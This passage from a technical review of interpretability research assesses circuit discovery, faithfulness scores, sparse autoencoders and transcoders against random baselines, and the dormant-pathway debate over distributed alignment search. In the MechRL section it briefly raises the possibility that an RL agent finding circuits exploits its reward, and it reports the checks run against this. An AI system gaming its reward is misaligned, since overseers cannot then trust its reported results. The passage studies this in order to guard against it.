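Their own figures allow a different interpretation. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%. The remaining edges included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second circuit, which scores 100% when it runs alone. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is ablated. In both cases, the network doesn't simply contain two independent mechanisms that can each do the task in normal operation. The search optimised the circuits under zero ablation, and may have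 found subgraphs that work well under that artificial condition.

### One mechanism behind many circuits

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits that look different can work the same way. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and must continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits.

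The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, which a researcher might have taken as evidence that the models process them differently. Three further tests pointed the other way:

- Edges found only with one frequency band also improved performance on the others.
- A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
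- Activations from runs with rare tokens could replace those from runs with common tokens, and vice versa, without disrupting the computation.

Repeated searches within a single band also returned different edges, so some of the variation came from the search itself. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or inside individual components.

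This result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues. Makou and colleagues ran an ordinary search repeatedly and found variations around a common core, while Chen and colleagues penalised overlap and found circuits with almost no common core. A difference between two circuits from ordinary searches is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms, but a common core doesn't prove that no other circuit would pass the faithfulness tests.

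The opposite mistake is also possible, because one faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a standard circuit search in Llama 3.1 8B on a half-and-half mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
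|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the addition and boxes circuits, though its score made it look like the best explanation of the three. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit and 28% with both.

The same can happen within what researchers regard as a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence, and found a circuit for each variant. Both circuits remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Wu and colleagues found that sentence templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for such a task, since people can phrase it in countless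 ways. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each before searching for circuits.

### Faithfulness scores that prefer the worse circuit

If many circuits pass, a researcher needs the faithfulness score to rank them correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does on fourteen tasks. Four used pretrained language models with published circuits, and ten used small models built to contain a known mechanism. Running four search methods 30 times on each task gave 1,680 circuits, each cut to the size of its task's reference circuit.

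They scored faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. Then they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts, always with resampling. (For one task, comparing years, they measured how often the answer was correct.) They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the four tasks with pretrained models. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each edge's importance from gradients, ACDC removes edges one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep.

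| Search method | Scored with resampling | Scored with mean ablation | Scored with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Misranking was less common in the models with known mechanisms, at 8.7% of pairs with resampling, 12.0% with mean ablation and 28.9% with zero ablation. Changing the scoring formula reduced misranking only slightly in the pretrained models. With resampling, two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs, against 18.0% for the main score.

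The rates for resampling make the problem look worse than it is, because the preferred circuit in a misranked pair did worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the search method. With 100 test prompts and three replacements for each, one point is about three runs out of 300, so many of these pairs are nearly tied. Larger losses were more common with other ablations. With zero ablation, the preferred circuit in misranked Edge-SP pairs did worse by 11.75 points on average.

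"Worse" also refers only to the circuits' answers, which Geng and colleagues still judge with the rest of the network ablated. They present this test as only one requirement for recovering a mechanism. The published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with the model on 34% of the new prompts, and several searches found circuits that did better.

They attribute the misranking to the altered signals that a circuit receives when the rest of the model is ablated. A circuit may score well because it tolerates these signals, even if a lower-scoring circuit is closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the intact model's signals, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and worked on new prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so this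 result strongly supports their explanation only if the same search would rarely overturn a correct ranking. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough, so a circuit's rank can depend on a few inputs from outside it.

### An agent trained to find circuits

Automated search makes these weaknesses more important because it optimises the score directly. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, took this a step further by training an agent with reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent starts with 3,000 edges that EAP-IG rated as most important, out of about 32,000. It removes edges in batches until it decides to stop. Its reward for each step is the change in

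w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a penalty for falling below the target, and the weight λ is large enough to make this rarely worthwhile. Above the target, extra faithfulness earns nothing.

Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours and then used it on seven new ones without further training. A circuit might score well only because the agent had learned to exploit the reward, so he ran three checks:

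- Ground-truth recovery: does the circuit contain the components that earlier researchers had identified? For the six new behaviours with named components, the circuits contained most or all of them, for example 7 of 7 for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.
- Necessity: does the behaviour disappear when the circuit is removed from the full model? The remaining network's faithfulness was between −0.05 and 0.04.
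- Specificity: does a random circuit of the same size fail? Its faithfulness was 0.00 every time.

Ground-truth recovery is the only one of the three checks that uses information from outside the faithfulness score. But as reported, it measures only recall, so a circuit that contained every component would get a perfect score. The circuits in this check had between 480 and 1,175 edges in a graph with 158 nodes, or about three to seven edges per node. That is enough to include many components that the earlier researchers did not name.

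The random circuit is an easy control, because most edges in the network have little to do with any one behaviour. Khadka also compared the agent's circuits with a harder control, the same number of edges from the top of EAP-IG's ranking. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours, so the agent had learned something beyond the ranking it was given. But ACDC found smaller circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.9 on nine of the ten. For the behaviour of comparing years, ACDC needed 84 edges and the agent kept 464, so most of the agent's edges weren't needed to pass the test.

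Showing that a circuit is necessary doesn't show that it is the only explanation either. Chen and colleagues' two circuits would both pass a necessity test, since removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%. Comparing them with the published circuit could favour one of them, but Wang and colleagues also used ablation and patching to find that circuit, and their own search showed that it was incomplete.

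## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders compared with random baselines, from 2023

A single attention head or MLP layer can contribute to many unrelated computations. Neurons are smaller units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few features are active at a time. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find these directions without specifying in advance what each direction should represent.

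### Training and judging a sparse autoencoder

An SAE converts an activation x into a long list of feature values c, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of the matrix M. Training adjusts M and b to minimise the average of

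‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger α leaves fewer features active. Cunningham and colleagues kept every direction at length 1. Otherwise an SAE could halve its feature values and double the length of its directions, which would halve the penalty without reducing the number of active features. Many later designs have separate weights for the encoder, which computes the feature values, and the decoder, which contains the directions.

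Researchers judge an SAE by how few features are active at a time, how well descriptions of its features predict their activations, and how accurately it rebuilds the network's activations. For accuracy they often report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. Another common measure comes from running the network with reconstructions in place of the real activations:

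loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

H is the network's normal prediction loss, H_SAE is its loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero.

Loss recovered can make a mediocre reconstruction look good. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues' reconstructions raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 25 to 40, so the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing between 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The loss rose from ln 25 ≈ 3.22 to ln 40 ≈ 3.69. If setting the activations to zero gave a loss of 10, the loss recovered would still be (10 − 3.69) / (10 − 3.22), or 93%.

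A reconstruction can be perfect and very sparse without explaining anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, by containing a separate feature for each activation.

### The 2023 comparison with simpler baselines

Description scores were a more independent test, because SAE training doesn't optimise them. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method in the residual stream of Pythia-70M. In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher on average than the stream's individual dimensions, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Individual scores were often modest. For example, the first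 five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

The researchers had scored the features on a mixture of top and random excerpts, which can hide the faults of an overly broad description. When they used only random excerpts, all scores fell, but SAE features still beat the baselines. They also patched features in Pythia-410M on the indirect object identification task. Changing the model's output by a given amount took fewer SAE features than principal components, but this advantage disappeared when they trained a dictionary without the sparsity penalty.

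These results were persuasive because SAEs beat random directions on a score they weren't trained to optimize, and an intervention supported the same conclusion. But every baseline used activations from the same trained model. The comparison therefore showed that SAE features were easier to describe than other directions in those activations, but it did not show that the features depended on anything the model had learned.

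### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty can favour a misleading feature over an accurate one. Suppose a network represents "mammal" and "pig" as perpendicular unit vectors m and p. Its activation is m for most mammals and m + p for pigs. An SAE with features m and p reconstructs both activations exactly. For a pig, both features have the value 1, so the penalty is 2α.

Now suppose the SAE keeps m but replaces p with (m + p)/√2, which also has length 1. This feature alone can rebuild a pig's activation, with the value √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41α if the "mammal" feature is zero for pigs. An encoder with its own weights can do this by computing the "mammal" feature as ReLU(m·x − p·x), which is 1 for other mammals and 0 for pigs.

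In one example of feature absorption, a sparse autoencoder's "mammal" feature comes to mean "mammal, except pigs". The reconstruction is still perfect, and the loss is lower because fewer features are active, but a researcher who uses the feature to detect mammals will miss every pig.

In real SAEs the exceptions can be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest for no obvious reason. A description score would barely reflect the gap, because the missing words would seldom appear in the test excerpts. Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in nearly all the SAE designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail and showed only slightly more absorption.

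### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, supplied the control that the 2023 comparison lacked. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- All weights random: they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
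- Embeddings kept: they did the same but kept the trained input and output embeddings, the weights that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.
- Before training: they used the weights that the Pythia project had saved before the first training step.

They also included a negative control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so the word "record", for example, would have a different vector at each occurrence.

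For each SAE, the researchers scored descriptions of 100 features by fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The researchers also published a random sample of ten features per version, two from every fourth layer from 0 to 16. Their scores average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for random weights with the embeddings kept, and 0.51 for the negative control. Explained variance was also generally closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the negative control.

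The similarity was weaker in small models, where features from random versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result that Heap and colleagues mention, in which description scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

A short calculation suggests why an SAE can find describable features in a random network. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

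Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse values z are the same. An SAE can therefore recover a pattern such as "active on this word" from the output even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers are also nonlinear, and in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the preserved or the added sparsity matters more in transformers.

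For example, one random feature from layer 16 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with the embeddings kept was active almost exclusively on "record". Its description, which is about documents, achievements and the preservation of history, scored 0.97, but a feature that merely identifies the token would get the same score.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, which is near zero when almost all the activation falls on one token. In the published sample from layers 12 and 16, average entropy was 0.39 for the trained model and 0.05 for the randomized version that kept the embeddings. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and a high description score. One in layer 20 was active on parts of many surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90.

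Defenders of SAEs can argue that the SAEs described both trained and random networks correctly, since a random network preserves the identity of its input tokens. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and do not deny that SAEs find more in trained models. They object to treating a high average description score as evidence of learned computation.

### SAEBench's version of the control

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using the trained model and its weights from before training. Description scores, this time from detection, were only slightly higher for the trained model. Other metrics separated the two more clearly:

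- Sparse probing selects the few SAE features that best distinguish two kinds of text and trains a probe on them. SAEs from the trained model did much better.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for instance one trained on data in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The researcher sets the SAE features for gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions. SAEs from the trained model did much better here too.
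- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the features for one class to zero and measures how much more this harms the probe for that class than the probes for other classes. SAEs from the random model scored higher.

The difference in sparse probing may come partly from the models rather than the SAEs. Probes on the residual stream, without an SAE, were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The trained model's SAEs therefore started from activations that were easier to classify.

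Karvonen and colleagues caution against treating the TPP result as evidence against the metric, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy, which makes the drops hard to compare between models. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the results in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which come from a single model, Gemma-2-2B. When the test zeroed 500 features, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE would have looked better than a trained one. When it zeroed ten, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

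### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder's directions instead. In a third, which they called the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let the decoder's directions move during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

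The table gives results for the BatchTopK SAE, a common design, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy uses a single SAE feature per concept, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing test transfers feature values between words, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
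|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Description scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Chanin's repeated runs suggest that a difference this small is barely distinguishable from noise.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it depends on choosing the best baseline for each metric. The random decoder comes closest to fully trained SAEs on probing but is far behind them on editing. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but is further behind on probing than the random decoder. Across all the models, layers and designs in the main statistical comparison, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 cases,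 better probing accuracy in 21 and better editing scores in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Under the 0.8 limit, a direction of length 1 can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a learned one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any particular feature, and training can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64.

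For description scores and probing, a random encoder is the more relevant control, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. The fully trained SAE clearly outperformed this control. Only about 30% of the random encoder's features had description scores above 0.7.

The editing score has a different weakness. It averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 (0 for the first and 1 for the second). In layer 19 of the same model, every version of the SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The random versions scored about as well as the fully trained SAE there mainly because the trained one was hardly better than no edit.

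Korznikov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against relying on reconstruction. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but only one, TopK, recovered as many as 43% of the true directions. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

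### Answers from SAE researchers

One possible defence of SAEs is that their features are meaningful in groups, even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving probes five features per concept instead of one. Fully trained SAEs then beat the best random baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%, which they consider a small advantage. They also argue that SAEs lose their main attraction if features are meaningful only in groups, since researchers label features and intervene on them one at a time.

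Chanin, who works on SAEs, responds by calling for better benchmarks. He recommends abandoning TPP and SCR at their usual settings. Of the metrics he tested, he finds the most reliable to be a larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. But when he compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, only seven of 34 measurements distinguished them reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

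Researchers still use description scores as evidence of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a language model whose architecture makes its activations sparse. It reports an average score of 0.87 for the model's neurons, against 0.61 for those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. This is good evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe. Scoring the neurons of a copy of the sparse model with random weights would show how much of the advantage depends on training.

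### Transcoders and the absolute-value example

SAEs reconstruct the activations at one point in a network, so they describe what the network represents there. A transcoder is a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. But the transcoder may produce the same output as the layer by a different method, in which case the traced connections describe the transcoder instead of the network.

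Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of this. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For an input of −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. On random, mostly zero inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With 5% repetition, the transcoder learned an extra feature for it:

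contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Let λ = 1 and b = 2. For x = p, the product p·x is 3, so the feature has the value 1 and contributes exactly p, the correct answer. The original method needs three active neurons for this input, while the transcoder needs one feature. Olah found that the transcoder also adjusted its ordinary features for the first three inputs so that they stayed inactive on p.

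The transcoder matches the original layer's output on p but computes it differently. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three outputs. The special feature's value falls to 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) as long as its other features stay inactive. A researcher who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input affects all three outputs.

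A transcoder that memorises a repeated input is not always making a mistake, because real models memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should have a feature for what its model has memorised. Here the original layer treats the repeated input p like any other input, so the memorisation comes entirely from the transcoder. The memorisation required both repetition and pressure towards sparsity, and increased with the product of the two.

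Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two respond to small changes. The Jacobian J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. For the first three inputs at p, the two tables are:

| | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between these tables to the training loss:

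‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In this example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the prediction error on p is zero. Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take too much compute, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, but the ordinary features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

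A transcoder might still get around the new penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features strongly affect the Jacobian but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah reports that a sparsity penalty closer to a simple count of active features helps considerably.

A perfect match between the Jacobians may not be desirable either. If the real layer uses superposition, its features share neurons, and its Jacobian will include small side effects of that sharing, which a clean explanation should leave out. Olah presents the work as preliminary and expects transcoders to have limited room to diverge, because each one replaces a single layer and must reproduce its output. The absolute-value example shows that a transcoder can still get the mechanism of a single layer wrong.

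## Patching along a learned direction, from 2023

A researcher who already has a hypothesis about one feature can search for it directly, without training an SAE. In indirect object identification, for example, GPT-2 small seems to pass along information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. If so, changing only that information should make the model output the other name.

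Many researchers look for a direction in activation space, a weighted combination of neurons, and patch only the activation's value along that direction. They do this because patching a whole component replaces everything it carries, which is too coarse for this test, while a network can spread a feature over too many neurons for single-neuron patches to work. That spread would explain why Huang and colleagues' single-neuron patches failed.

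### Distributed alignment search

The base run is the run that the researcher changes, and the source run supplies the new value. Let b and s be their activations at the same point in the network, and let v be a direction of length 1. Then:

patched activation = b + (v·s − v·b)v

The dot products v·b and v·s are the two activations' values along v. The patch replaces the first value with the second and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. To patch a subspace with several dimensions, the researcher does the same for several perpendicular directions at once.

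Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to learn such directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used it to look for the position of the repeated name:

1. Take a base prompt such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and a source prompt that starts "Then, John and Mary". The repeated name is second in the base prompt and first in the source prompt.
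2. Run the model on the base prompt while patching its activation along the current v.
3. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. The model should now act as if the repeated name came first, so it should avoid "Mary" and output "John".
4. Adjust v to raise the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", and repeat this with several hundred pairs of prompts.

Training therefore selects a direction for its effect on the output, without testing whether the network uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

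### The dormant-pathway illusion

A patch along v can change the output only if the value along v differs between the two prompts and the later layers respond to that value. Makelov and colleagues realised that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that its value differs between the prompts but does not affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning that changing its value would affect the output, but the value is about the same on both prompts. Patching along either direction alone does not change the answer, but patching along their sum can.

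They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though changing it would change the output. The third carries the signal.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so b = (1, 0, 1) and s = (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. Now take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

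v·s − v·b = 5/√2 − 1/√2 = 4/√2

patched activation = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

y = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is again exactly 5, although this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. The difference in h₁ pushes h₂ to 2, a value no input can produce. A researcher who judged the direction by its effect on the output would give it a perfect score.

### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 send the position signal to the name movers in later layers, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. That MLP has 3,072 hidden values, which its output matrix reduces to 768. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. Every direction in that space is disconnected, because it has no effect on the MLP's output.

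They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Their main score was the fractional decrease in the logit difference between the two names:

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before)

A decrease of 0% means no change, and 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. On a prompt with a logit difference of 3.3, a decrease of 46.7% leaves a difference of about 1.8. The table also gives the IIA, which here is the share of patches after which the model outputs the other name.

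| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole hidden layer made the model slightly more confident in the original name, but replacing only the layer's value along one direction removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in the null space. The MLP's output barely distinguished the two name orders in normal runs but distinguished them strongly after the one-direction patch.

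They accept the residual direction as highly faithful. Every direction in the residual stream is visible to some later component, so they defined the disconnected part as the part that the three main name movers can't read when deciding where to attend. Removing that part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal wrote that signal to this direction.

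Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the illusion should be common. Suppose one component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, and an MLP between them plays no part in the task. The MLP's output matrix can produce almost any residual direction, including the one that carries the signal, so the hidden layer contains a dormant direction. The MLP also receives the signal as input, so its hidden activations differ between the prompts, and some of this difference falls in the output matrix's null space. DAS can combine this difference with the dormant direction. They recommend training DAS on the residual stream instead, where all information at a token position must pass through the patched activation.

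### The link to fact editing

The same combination can change which fact a model recalls. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP layer.

This may solve a puzzle about ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output matrix W of one MLP:

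W′ = W + abᵀ

Here a and b are vectors; b determines which activations the edit responds to, and a determines what it adds to the output. Other researchers had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely matches an intervention along one direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the intervention stopped working.

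Using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger, who co-invented DAS, co-wrote both this reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises.

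Their central argument is that networks distribute information over many neurons, and a distributed representation need not avoid the null space of the next matrix. In the three-unit network, different inputs move the activation along (1, 0, 1), and half of that movement's squared length lies in h₁, which doesn't affect the output. Ordinary activation patching also copies variation that has no effect on the output. On this view, a method that finds a representation lying partly in a null space reveals a property of the network's geometry.

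The three-unit network supports them in another way, which Makelov and colleagues set out in their own appendix. The choice of h₁, h₂ and h₃ as axes is arbitrary. The same network can be described with three other perpendicular axes:

| New axis | Value for input x | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 |

The output is still (x/√2)·√2 = x, but the supposedly illusory direction now carries the signal, the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The old h₃ direction has become a combination of the disconnected and dormant axes. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description.

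Wu and colleagues also try to show that the test for an illusion rejects h₃. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights can read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along it moves the output from 1 only to 1.8. But they leave this vector at a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula needs a length of 1. After rescaling, which they expected to make the result worse for h₃, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. The illusory direction passes as well, because a network with a single output number has only one readable direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

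Their objections are stronger for the fact-recall experiment than for the name-position experiment. For fact recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Many directions could probably force one known answer, so success would reveal little about how the model recalls facts. The name-position experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences were new.

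For name position, Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 small performs the task with 91.6% accuracy. They also note that the logit score can exaggerate small changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50% although the model still prefers the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several heads write the position signal and several read it, so a component could matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this by showing a low IIA for heads they consider important. A direction trained on head 6 in layer 8 had an IIA of 0%, and one trained on heads 6 and 10, the two most important in the layer, had an IIA below 20%.

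### What Makelov and colleagues concede

Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of a true mechanism to contrast with an illusory one. They also concede that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position signal but have opposite effects. The sum and the difference of the disconnected and dormant directions would be such a pair. Their effects would cancel in a normal run, and patching along one of them would stop the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues prefer the simpler account, in which the MLP plays no part, but this assumes that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. If a researcher may redraw the axes across components, as in the toy network, the label "illusory" becomes much harder to defend.

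They give several reasons for their preference. Strong features that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task. Their best evidence comes from a null control. They replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and trained DAS on the resulting hidden activations. They then patched along the learned direction and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the original direction.

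This control shows that DAS can find an effective direction in this position even if the MLP has learned nothing, so a successful patch is no evidence that training gave the MLP a role in the task. The control doesn't refute Wu and colleagues' claim that the hidden activations carry the signal, since a random layer also passes on information from its input.

### Parts with a larger effect than the whole

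In GPT-2, patching along the learned residual direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from replacing the entire residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a representation can have a larger effect than patching all of it.

Let Δ = s − b be the full change in the activation, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning that the response is treated as a straight line, the effects are:

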